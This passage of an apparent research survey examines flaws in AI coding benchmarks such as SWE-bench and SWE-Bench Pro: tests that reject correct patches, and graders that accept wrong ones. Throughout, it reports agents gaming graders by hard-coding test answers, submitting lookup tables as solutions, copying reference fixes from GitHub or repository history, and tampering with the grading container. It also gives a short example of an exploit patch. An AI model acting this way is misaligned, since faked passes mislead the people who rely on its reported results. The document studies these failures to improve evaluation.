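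The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the problems, the tests enforced particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI says the tests reject correct submissions in all 59.4%, but the breakdown clearly supports this only for the 54.3% in the first two groups.

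The figure applies to problems selected because a model failed them. Models often fail tasks with unfair tests, so this set probably has a larger share of them than the full benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the flawed share of the full benchmark would be 16.4%. The true share is probably higher, because a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorised the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. While working on it, the model wrote that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. Over-strict tests can therefore favour a model that was trained on the project's later history over an equally good one that has only the instruction.

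OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation five months later. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and earlier model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, agents based on OpenAI's Codex inspected each repository, ran its tests and studied failed attempts. They did this several times for each task before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

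Of the 286 tasks under review, the agents and the researcher judged 200 (70%) broken, and the engineers judged 249 (87%) broken. OpenAI reports these as 27.4% and 34.1% of the whole benchmark and summarises them as about 30%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both totals leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

The engineers formed a first judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the gold patch before they could use the pipeline's analysis or the agents' transcripts. The gold patch lets a reviewer trace a strange requirement to the line of code that produced it. It could also bias the reviewer, since an arbitrary choice seems more natural to someone who has just read it. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for this effect in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, using two language models as judges. Adding the reference made the judges agree more often, but it changed their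 joint verdict on 5 of 138 tasks, while repeating the original run changed 6. This suggests that the bias is small for models, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of people.

The two reviews assigned overlapping categories of fault in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels. The engineers were also much more likely to object that the tests checked too little, which was their most common complaint on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% for the agents. That 5.3-point difference could account for most of the 6.7-point gap between the two totals, although other categories may have shifted too. Both totals include tasks whose tests check too little and so let wrong solutions through, so neither measures how often SWE-Bench Pro rejects correct work.

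### Loosening the tests and grading again

A reviewer's opinion that a test is unfair is hard to confirm. A wrong patch that passes proves that a test is too weak, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu tried to get around this problem by removing the suspect requirements and regrading old patches.

The researchers first gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, only the instruction and the tests for each task. Each model had to judge whether the tests would accept every correct solution that competent developers working in the repository might write without having seen the tests or the original fix. The researchers flagged a task when both models judged that the tests would not. Among tasks whose status was already known, mostly from human reviews, this method caught 89% of those with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117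 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

They then searched the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified for patches that had failed tests for the requested change but broken nothing else, and found 2,186 on 108 of the flagged tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to remove requirements that the instruction doesn't specify. The researchers used a rewritten test only if the reference and the previously accepted patches still passed and the unfixed code still failed. Of the 2,186 patches, 61% passed the new tests.

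One of these tasks is to move pylint's stored data out of a hidden folder in the user's home directory and follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The hidden test requires the system's cache directory instead. All 30 submitted patches failed, but all of them passed once the test accepted other reasonable locations.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers needed a comparison. They had the same model loosen the tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the old test had covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong patches that passed for the same reason. For example, the new pylint test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

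The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many flagged tests reject correct work, although it doesn't give the exact share. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions, which they treat as an upper limit. Claude Opus 5.5 also did part of the judging and all of the rewriting, so the two steps were not independent.

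### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues examined the same 731 tasks to decide which to repair and which to drop. After two rounds of preliminary repairs, they ran two audits, using a different method to look for faults in each.

In the artifact audit, a language model compared each instruction with the test lists and the reference patch without running any code. It looked for problems such as requirements missing from the instruction, contradictions, and text that gave away the solution. A human auditor reviewed its findings, and 161 tasks remained suspect.

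The failure audit ran four agent setups on every task, then used a model to read each failed run and attribute the failure to the agent or the task. It flagged 54 tasks, including the one with `Sample.app`. The artifact audit had missed 39 of these, so the two audits flagged 200 tasks in total. Some faults are hard to find by reading the task and appear only when the tests reject a capable agent's reasonable solution.

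Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the flags, or about two hours per flagged task. Their rule was that if the reference adds behaviour that a hidden test checks, the instruction must state that behaviour, but not how the reference implements it. A flag from either audit did not prove a fault. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because the instruction did not give away the solution.

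A final review of the whole set led to changes in another 340 tasks. In total, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 in SWE-Bench Pro V2. The table counts each task once, under the defect its main change addressed.

| Main defect | Effect on grading | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction doesn't state | Correct solutions fail | 119 | 22 |
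| The instruction contradicts the tests | Correct solutions fail | 10 | 5 |
| The verifier or environment decides the score | Mostly, correct solutions fail | 228 | 19 |
| The instruction gives away test or solution details | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | Incomplete solutions can pass | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |

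The 480 repaired tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but this doesn't mean that two thirds of the original scores were wrong. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to files used in grading, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests. Unstated requirements and contradictions together account for 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark. The comparable figure from Aggarwal and Hu's judges is 35% of the same 731 tasks, which is higher partly because they flagged a task if even one reasonable solution would fail.

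The engineers never changed a hidden test to match an instruction. If an instruction left out a value or a name, they usually added it. If a test checked how the reference was written, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution. They also discarded a task whose instruction specified one type of input object while the test supplied another, because the fault was in the test.

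Unlike loosening tests, adding details to the instruction preserves what the tests check, but it leaves the agent fewer decisions to make. For `Sample.app`, the new instruction says to remove the extension, and all five systems the researchers tested on the repaired task solved it. They report on 27 instruction repairs. In 18 of those tasks, every original setup had failed, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of the 18. The better instructions probably explain most of this improvement, though the verifier had changed as well.

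New tests can bring the problem back. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses SWE-ABS, a project that used the reference patches to generate stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. On 53 of the 500 tasks, the SWE-ABS researchers found new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference, and they revised or removed those tests. *SpecGuardBench* (2026), which evaluates checks written by agents, detects such tests by creating valid alternatives that change only code the specification leaves open. Any check that rejects one of these alternatives counts as a false alarm.

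### Solving the task again from the instruction alone

An engineer who has just edited an instruction is a poor judge of whether it is clear, because they already know what the tests require. Dan and colleagues therefore released an edited instruction only after a blind re-implementation.

1. An engineer confirms that a requirement is missing, points to the line in the tests that enforces it, and adds it to the instruction.
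2. A second engineer, who has seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, receives the edited instruction.
3. That engineer writes a complete solution from it.
4. The hidden tests grade this solution. If it passes, the edited instruction can go into the benchmark.

The original `Sample.app` task shows why an independent solution is stronger evidence than rerunning the reference. The reference removes the suffix regardless of the instruction, so it would pass every time. An engineer working from the original text could easily write a solution that returns "Sample.app". It would fail, and the test log would show the difference between that name and the expected one. Someone could then check the instruction and see that the engineer had followed it.

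A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If n independent correct solutions all pass, the 95% upper limit on the share of correct solutions that the tests reject is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 95% for one solution, 45% for five, and 26% for ten. After a single pass, half of all competent engineers could still read the instruction differently.

The engineer may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the instruction. The engineers here worked in languages they write professionally, so they probably share many habits with the project's maintainers. If everyone would sort a list alphabetically without being told to, the solution will match the tests even though the instruction doesn't mention order. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) controls for this with a group that builds the same thing without the specification, and concludes that agreement between implementers is not enough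 to judge a specification's quality. A benchmark may still be able to rely on habits that nearly everyone shares.

Cost is the main obstacle to using more engineers. At two hours per solution, writing ten solutions for every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2 would take almost 13,000 hours. Agents are much cheaper, and at least one leading system solves each of the 642 tasks, though even the best system fails four. But the original fixes are public and older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't stop a model from remembering them. An agent that passes may therefore have relied on the original fix.

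### A grader that fits only the reference

Patches that agents have already submitted are still useful for checking changes to a grader. If a patch passed before a change and fails after it, and nothing else is different, the change probably caused the failure. This is true whether or not the agent remembered the fix.

Ding and colleagues used this approach to study what happens when a grader loses its network connection. Benchmark makers have good reasons to cut the connection, such as stopping agents from downloading the published fix. But Go projects list the outside packages they need, called modules, and the grader often downloads them when it runs. Without a connection, a correct patch that needs a module missing from the container will fail to build.

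The researchers drew 312 accepted patches from 120 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. They ran each patch three times with simulated network access, three times offline, and three times offline with the modules it needed. They could evaluate 281 of the patches, and none of these failed offline. But the three setups were identical for the 222 patches in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They differed only for the other 59, which were in Go and came from 25 tasks.

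With 59 passes and no failures, the formula gives an upper limit of 4.95% on the share of accepted patches that the grader rejects. The researchers wanted to test whether that share was at least 3%, but ruling that out would take 99 passes. The limit also assumes that the patches are independent, which is doubtful when several solve the same task. If tasks are counted instead of patches, the limit rises to 11.3% of tasks. The researchers also excluded another 13 Go patches that they couldn't evaluate, some of which may have had missing modules.

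A different offline setup did reject accepted patches. Lego-RL, a system for training coding agents, caches the modules that the reference patch needs so the grader can work without a network. Ding and colleagues reconstructed such caches for 11 tasks, chosen because the reference changes the project's modules. Without the cache, the reference failed offline on 8 tasks. With it, the reference passed on all 11, so by the usual check the cache had fixed the grader.

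They then graded 15 accepted patches from seven of these tasks, and six failed every run. When the researchers supplied the modules those patches needed, all six passed every run. On one task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, patches from three models used versions of a library that weren't in the cache. The reference doesn't need those versions, so rerunning it could not have shown that they were missing.

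The researchers picked tasks where the problem was likely to occur, so six out of 15 can't be used to estimate how common it is. They also tried such caches on five more tasks from their main sample and its later extension, and none of the patches they could evaluate there stopped passing. Still, the six cases show that a grader can reject accepted patches while the reference passes every time. Ding and colleagues recommend replaying accepted patches from several models whenever the grading environment changes, which takes computing time but no new human labels.

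### How much an engineer should have to infer

ProgramBench avoids some of these problems by giving the agent the reference as a compiled program. Yang and colleagues treat the program as the complete specification. The agent can run it to find out, for example, whether its output begins with two spaces. The hidden tests check only behaviour a user could observe, so they can't require a particular function name.

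But the agent can look up a behaviour only if it thinks to try it. The test writer was itself an agent with access to the source code, so it could find commands that a user would never guess. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and report that no test uses an option or subcommand missing from the program's documentation. A critic who later looked through the tests disagrees about seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. The critic says its tests use two subcommands that the agent's documentation doesn't mention, one that finds runs of a repeated letter and one that counts short sequences. If the critic is right, the audit missed at least one task, and an agent could reproduce everything in the documentation and still fail. One such case doesn't show how many other tasks are affected.

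Yang and colleagues also argue that obscure behaviour makes a task hard rather than impossible, and that exploring a program thoroughly is part of the skill they want to measure. This argument is more convincing for an unusual combination of documented options than for a command whose name the agent would have to guess. MirrorCode, a similar benchmark, is limited to hand-picked programs that seemed feasible for a human engineer to rebuild under similar conditions.

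A broader reply is that filling gaps in incomplete instructions is also part of a real engineer's job. One developer asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, the version-control program. The result let users commit and modify files outside the repository, which is dangerous. The instructions hadn't forbidden this, so a strict auditor would call a test for it unfair. Adding the rule to the instructions would make the test fair, but the task would no longer show whether the agent could think of the danger on its own. When the developer tried a stronger model a few times, three quarters of the runs had the same fault.

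The studies in this section differ on which tested behaviours the instruction must state. Dan and colleagues want it to state every tested behaviour that the reference adds. Aggarwal and Hu also accept an unstated behaviour when there is only one reasonable choice, and OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the repository so that they could see which gaps in the instruction the surrounding code would fill. Under these looser standards, a test that forbids changes to files outside the repository could be fair even if the instruction doesn't mention the restriction.

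Blind re-implementation could help decide such cases. A benchmark maker could give ten engineers the short instruction and count how many prevent the problem without being told. If nine do, a competent engineer can reasonably infer the requirement. It is hard to imagine nine out of ten engineers choosing the name `get_annotation`, or adding a second leading space when the example shows one.

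## When wrong or copied solutions pass

A grader can also pass a solution that doesn't do what the instruction asks. Often the agent made an honest attempt but missed a case that no hidden test covers. Sometimes the code passes by exploiting a weakness in the grader, for example by handling only the inputs used in the tests. This is called evaluator exploitation or reward hacking, and it looks the same in the test log as an honest mistake.

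The reference solution helps because anyone can run it on inputs that the tests leave out and compare its results with the submission's.

### Running two solutions side by side

Differential testing means giving the same input to two programs and looking for differences in what they do. For a coding benchmark, it goes roughly like this:

1. Choose inputs that the hidden tests don't use, preferably ones that reach the code that the patches changed.
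2. Run the reference twice on each input, and drop any input whose result changes between runs.
3. Run the submission on the remaining inputs in the same environment.
4. For each difference, read the instruction and decide whether it settles which result is right.
5. If the instruction shows that the submission is wrong, turn that input into a new test.

The duration library from earlier can serve as an example. A user complained that "1h 30m" gives 3600 seconds instead of 5400, and the repository already had tests for "1h30m" and "45s". An agent could guess all three graded inputs from this and submit a lookup table:

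```python
ANSWERS = {"1h 30m": 5400, "1h30m": 5400, "45s": 45}

def parse_duration(text):
    return ANSWERS.get(text, 0)
```

The table passes all three tests, but it returns 0 for the input "2h 15m", while the reference returns 8100. The user's report is enough to show that 0 is wrong, since the user obviously wanted spaces to work for every duration.

The honest fix from the first section, which deletes all spaces but keeps the old split, passes the same three tests. Here are both submissions on four new inputs:

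| New input | Reference | Lookup table | Honest fix | Does the user's report settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2h 15m` | 8100 | 0 | 8100 | Yes, the answer is 8100. |
| `1h`, a tab, `30m` | 5400 | 0 | 3600 | Not clearly. The user mentioned only a space. |
| `1 h 30 m` | 0 | 0 | 5400 | Not clearly, but 5400 is the more sensible answer. |
| empty text | 0 | 0 | error | No. |

The honest fix differs from the reference on three inputs and the lookup table differs on only two, so counting differences would make the table look better. The reference's last two results are accidental. It returns 0 for "1 h 30 m" because its search pattern only matches a number and unit that are next to each other. It returns 0 for empty text because the maintainer happened to remove the split that used to crash there. If these two results became new tests, the honest fix would fail them and the lookup table would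 pass, because it returns 0 by default.

Differential testing can also miss bugs. If a bug affects 5% of possible inputs, 12 random inputs have a 46% chance of triggering it. Inputs aimed at the changed code are more likely to expose it, but finding no difference is still weak evidence that two patches behave alike.

### How often accepted patches behave differently

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* describes PatchDiff, a tool that searches for differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the human reference patch. The researchers ran it on accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified and judged the results by hand. PatchDiff traces which functions the project's own tests call on the way to the changed code, and selects up to ten of those closest to the change. For each function, it gives a language model both patches, and the model writes tests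 that should pass with one and fail with the other. If a test fails with both, the model gets two rounds to repair it.

One of these tasks, from the algebra library SymPy, concerns a function that creates a point in the plane. With automatic evaluation turned off, the function's check for imaginary coordinates also rejected ordinary ones. The maintainers corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff's test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the reference rejects and the agent's patch accepts. The agent's patch is wrong, because nobody had asked for such points to be allowed.

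The researchers inspected 77 of the agent patches that behaved differently from the maintainers' patches and found 28.6% of them certainly wrong. In 46.8%, the two patches made similar changes with small divergences, and in 27.3% the agent changed more behaviour than the maintainers did. The researchers also ran all of each project's existing tests, whereas SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix touched. Of the patches SWE-bench had accepted, 7.8% failed the full set of tests. The researchers estimate that the two weaknesses together inflate reported scores by a little more than six percentage points.

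*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison on training data. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working projects, so each task's reference is the original code. Its makers trained a model on 5,016 recorded agent runs, which they kept because the patches passed the tests. If one of those patches is wrong, the model learns a wrong solution.

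For 873 of the patches, one per task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Of these patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue describes. The model then reviewed that second group and judged 6.9% of all 873 patches to be wrong. One of them, in a library that colours source code, loads only 400 of 589 supported languages. Another checks for the random seeds used in the tests and returns stored answers.

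The first model marked 60 patches as wrong. A second model, run without those verdicts, marked 56 of the same patches as wrong, along with 32 others. No person checked any of them. In 15 of the differences that the first review classified as harmless, the agent had followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

The share of accepted patches judged wrong depends heavily on the reviewer. This is clearest on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch. Rajan examined 1,344 accepted patches from five leading models and found that 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on a requirement stated in the instruction. Two model reviewers both called 47 of those 542 wrong, and a stricter third review confirmed 12 of the 47, or 0.9% of all the patches examined.

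In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rejected 1,240 of 2,848 accepted patches (43.5%) on the same benchmark, DeepSWE. Their auditing agent lists the requirements in the instruction, looks for ones that a patch may violate, and writes tests for them. It keeps only tests that the reference passes, and a second agent discards tests that require more than the instruction does. Across five benchmarks, this procedure rejected 1,545 of 4,487 accepted patches (34.4%).

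The two audits covered different sets of patches, but before any review Rajan's rate was 40%, close to the other audit's 43.5%. Most of the nearly fifty-fold gap in the final figures probably comes from how strictly each audit judged what the instruction determines. Rajan counted a patch only if three reviews in a row went against it, and calls the result a lower bound. Yao and colleagues relied on one reviewing agent. It is hard to say which figure is more accurate without people checking a sample from both.

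### A test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails

Once someone has shown that an accepted patch is wrong, the benchmark needs a test that will catch it. Rajan accepts a new test only if the reference solution passes it, which screens out broken tests, and the wrong patch fails it, which screens out tests that miss the error.

Running the tests on both the reference solution and the exploit exposed different faults. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the reference, often because of simple mistakes such as a wrong import path. A model judge then read each test and predicted whether it would block its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of the positive predictions by running the tests, and 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the reference and 16 passed on both solutions, so they didn't block the exploit.

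A wider search of the SWE-smith data brought the number of wrong fixes to 324. Rajan obtained a test that met both conditions for 290 of them, but none of the tests the models wrote for the other 34 met both.

Rajan also used this rule to look for exploitable tasks in current benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to get passing grades without solving the tasks, once with only the information an agent has and once with the hidden tests as well. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In each case, a patch passed the hidden tests but failed a new test that the reference passed. One patch replaced a program for rewriting search queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

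These tasks come from the benchmark that engineers had just repaired, where the reference always passes and the empty patch always fails. The true share of exploitable tasks could be much higher than 23%, because another 35 tasks had passing patches whose correctness Rajan could not determine. But the 23% measures how often a model can cheat successfully when it tries to, partly with access to the hidden tests. Ordinary submissions are probably wrong in this way far less often. On DeepSWE, the same attack succeeded on 8% of tasks, while Rajan confirmed errors in only 0.9% of the passing patches on the leaderboard.

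The rate also depends on the attacker. In an earlier experiment on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The figures fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on inputs stated in the issue. Both models had seen the first 30 lines of the reference, which they were told not to reproduce.

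Some graders check output files instead of code. To test these, Rajan damaged the reference's output in known ways, for example by scaling numbers, shuffling rows or deleting values. This method resembles the deliberately broken copies of the reference described earlier, but doesn't require access to the program. Of the graders for 40 scientific tasks, 35 rejected every clearly wrong output. Four accepted numbers that were too far off, and one checked so few properties of a table that the table could pass with most of its contents missing.

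### When new tests copy the reference's accidents

A test can be unfair even when the reference passes it and a submission fails it. In the duration example, a test that expects 0 for empty text unfairly fails the honest fix. Running a test on both solutions shows only that they behave differently, so someone still has to show that the submission is wrong. The risk of unfair tests grows when a model writes many of them while looking at the reference.

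In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified while avoiding this. A model first wrote tests for code near each fix, including lines that its earlier tests never ran. It then produced altered versions of the reference. If a wrong version still passed, the model wrote a test to reject it. If a version failed but was judged equivalent to the reference in at least two of three model votes, the model loosened the test responsible.

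The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had accepted from 30 leading agents (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. These figures include the 53 tasks mentioned in the previous section, whose new tests the researchers had to correct. Without those tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683. So if the researchers found all the faulty tests, most of the rejections came from tasks without any.

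One example from Yu and colleagues shows that it can be hard to decide whether a patch is wrong. A Django issue asks for a change in how Django starts the PostgreSQL command-line program and passes it the password. The reference solution also converts the password to text, but 25 accepted patches don't. Those patches work for every text password but fail if the password in the settings file is a number. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong because they would fail for a user with a numeric password. Someone applying the strict rule from the repair of SWE-Bench Pro would object that the issue never mentions such passwords.

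Yao and colleagues describe the problem with three sets of behaviour. Write B(T) for what the existing tests check, B(P) for what the instruction requires and B(G) for everything the reference does. On a well-formed task,

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

A fair new test checks something that the task requires and the existing tests miss. A test written from the reference alone can check something that the reference does but the task doesn't require. This is why Yao and colleagues write their tests from the instruction and use the reference only to confirm the expected result.

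The method assumes that the reference meets every requirement. If the reference misses one, a fair test of that requirement fails on the reference, and the method discards the test. If the instruction in the duration example had asked for "1 h 30 m" to work, the reference would be wrong, and the method could never produce a test that shows the error.

Three of these studies examined accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified and arrived at very different rates:

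| Study | What had to happen for a patch to count | Share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | A generated test shows any difference from the reference | 29.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | The patch fails a strengthened test suite | 19.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | The patch fails a test of a requirement in the instruction, and a model upholds the test | 7.6% |

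The patches come from different agents, which may explain part of the spread. Still, the rates fall as the definitions narrow from any difference towards a violated requirement.

Running new tests on several correct solutions is a direct way to find which tests are unfair. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected patches from many agents for the 619 tasks in *SWEPATCHTEST*, with an average of 45 patches per task that pass the official tests and 89 that fail them. They asked coding agents to write tests for each issue and ran these tests on every patch.

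The best configuration, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, generated tests that met the usual standard for a valid suite in 59.3% of tasks, failing on the old code and passing on the reference. The tests also classified all the remaining patches correctly in only 9.2% of tasks. This requirement is strict because there are about 133 patches per task, so even a suite with an independent 99% chance of classifying each patch correctly would classify them all correctly in only 26% of tasks.

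On average, the best configuration's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. If a benchmark maker had checked these tests only against the reference solution, any test the reference passed would have seemed sound.

Lu and colleagues examine one such test for the web server Caddy. The issue is a request for a global setting to accept several network addresses. The generated test requires an error when the setting is empty. The reference happens to return that error, but the issue doesn't require it, and the test rejects a correct patch that behaves differently. The test also doesn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check even though the issue doesn't specify it, so it accepts a patch labelled incorrect.

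A patch is labeled "correct" if it passes the official tests, so the labels can be wrong. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or tied to one implementation, but some of the remaining "correct" patches probably contain bugs. A new test that rightly rejects one of these patches loses credit, so the true acceptance rate is probably somewhat higher than 50.2%. The researchers also removed issues for which all their test-writing models easily produced a valid test, so the figures apply to harder tasks.

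### Tests kept back from the agent

Instead of adding tests after agents have finished, a benchmark maker can write two sets at the start and show the agent only one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is the gap

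Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The reference implementation passes both sets of tests, so an agent could in principle score 100% on each and have no gap. Its length, between 1,500 and 110,000 lines, also serves as a measure of task size. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in that length, although the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). They don't compare the outputs of submissions with those of the reference.

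In an actual case like the lookup table in the duration example, an agent asked to write a C compiler submitted a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the table because it selected versions by their scores on the visible tests.

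Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, but unfinished or badly designed software would produce the same gap, as would held-out tests that add requirements. The researchers say theirs add none, but the reference's perfect score can't confirm this, for the reasons in the previous section.

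Showing the agent more tests doesn't reliably close the gap either. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, are more sceptical about held-out tests. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, kept back 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten), and let the agents read and edit the rest. A model judge read each problem and the final code. People then reviewed the submissions that the judge or the tests flagged.

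Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristics (shortcuts that work for many inputs without solving the problem), and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both sets of tests. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged one submission and, as far as the reviewers could tell, missed nothing. The researchers concluded that held-out tests added very little to the judge.

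This is evidence against relying on held-out tests, but it rests on only 12 confirmed cases. The judge's task was also easy, since contest programs are short and have precise specifications, and Gabor and colleagues mention other work in which judges did much worse on SWE-bench tasks. The held-out tests in Gabor and colleagues' study were a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones, so a shortcut that passes one set will often pass the other. SpecBench's held-out tests differ from the visible ones by design, and differential testing can target suspicious parts of a particular submission with new inputs. It would be sensible to use a model judge to find suspicious code, then run a test on both the reference and the submission to confirm the suspicion.

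Nine of the contest problems had unfair tests, and agents cheated far more on them. In one of these problems, any pair of numbers with a certain property is a correct answer. For one input, a huge number of pairs qualify, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1), presumably because a reference program printed it. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems and on one of the other 145. Honest solutions to some of the nine were almost certain to fail, so hard-coding on those reflects the tests as much as the agent.

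### When the agent has the answer

None of these comparisons can detect an agent that copies the reference. The copy behaves exactly like the original, so it passes any test that anyone could add, fair or unfair. Detecting it requires evidence about how the agent produced its patch.

Benchmarks built from public projects are especially vulnerable to copying, because the fix is usually online. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, about two thirds, so copying doesn't prove that an agent lacked the ability to solve a task. The other 114 passes probably depended on the download, although some may have been lost to ordinary variation between runs.

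SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, gives a better idea of that variation because it counts changes in both directions. Dan and colleagues report that blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. Chance alone should have split these 201 changes about evenly. If roughly 15 passes were also lost by chance, the restrictions caused about 170 of the 186 losses.

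The answer can also be inside the container. If the repository's stored history includes later changes, an agent can find the official fix without any network connection. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, searched 3,810 passing runs for this and other shortcuts. Model judges confirmed a violation only if the record showed how the agent had got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, they compared tasks that all the listed models from the same developer had passed, except that the newest models had passed fewer of them:

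| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

The runs had different levels of access to the network and the repository's history, so the table doesn't measure how inclined each model is to cheat. Some of the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 also occurs because a model that stops copying may fail the task, and failed tasks aren't counted. But Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had a confirmed violation, and the judges confirmed violations on only four of all the tasks Fable 5.1 passed. It therefore passed at least 20 of the 24 with no confirmed violation, which again suggests that many of the tasks with copied solutions could have been solved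 without copying.

Closing a leak takes more than blocking the route that one agent used. Luo and colleagues describe a repair that stopped the recorded exploit but left the same information available by another route. They now replay the old exploit, run fresh agents on the repaired task, and audit the new passes. Dan and colleagues found that after they blocked network access, some agents that could no longer fetch a fix altered software packages in the container where the grader would later run. They now transfer only the agent's patch to a clean copy of the container. An agent that changed only its environment therefore submits an empty patch, which the grader is known to reject.

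Memorised solutions are harder to deal with, because a model that saw the fix during training doesn't need access to it during the test. A patch that closely resembles the reference suggests memorisation, but an honest engineer may write the same patch. Rajan had this problem when asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches that pass the tests. When the model hadn't seen the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches were identical to the reference apart from trivial details. When it had seen an excerpt of the reference and knew to avoid it, only 6 of 141 were. The model may have remembered the fixes, or the fix may simply be the shortest code that passes.

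A match is stronger evidence of copying when fewer people would produce it independently. If half of all engineers would write the same one-line fix, a match can at most double the odds that the agent copied. If only one in a thousand would choose the same helper names, comments and unrelated clean-up, a match can multiply the odds by up to a thousand. It is therefore more useful to compare details that the instruction doesn't determine, and the blind re-implementations described earlier could show how often engineers arrive at them on their own. For copies from the repository's history, Luo and colleagues compare the submitted patch with the text that the agent's commands displayed. This is stronger evidence than resemblance because it can show that the commands had displayed the answer before the agent wrote it.

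## Human code as a performance bar

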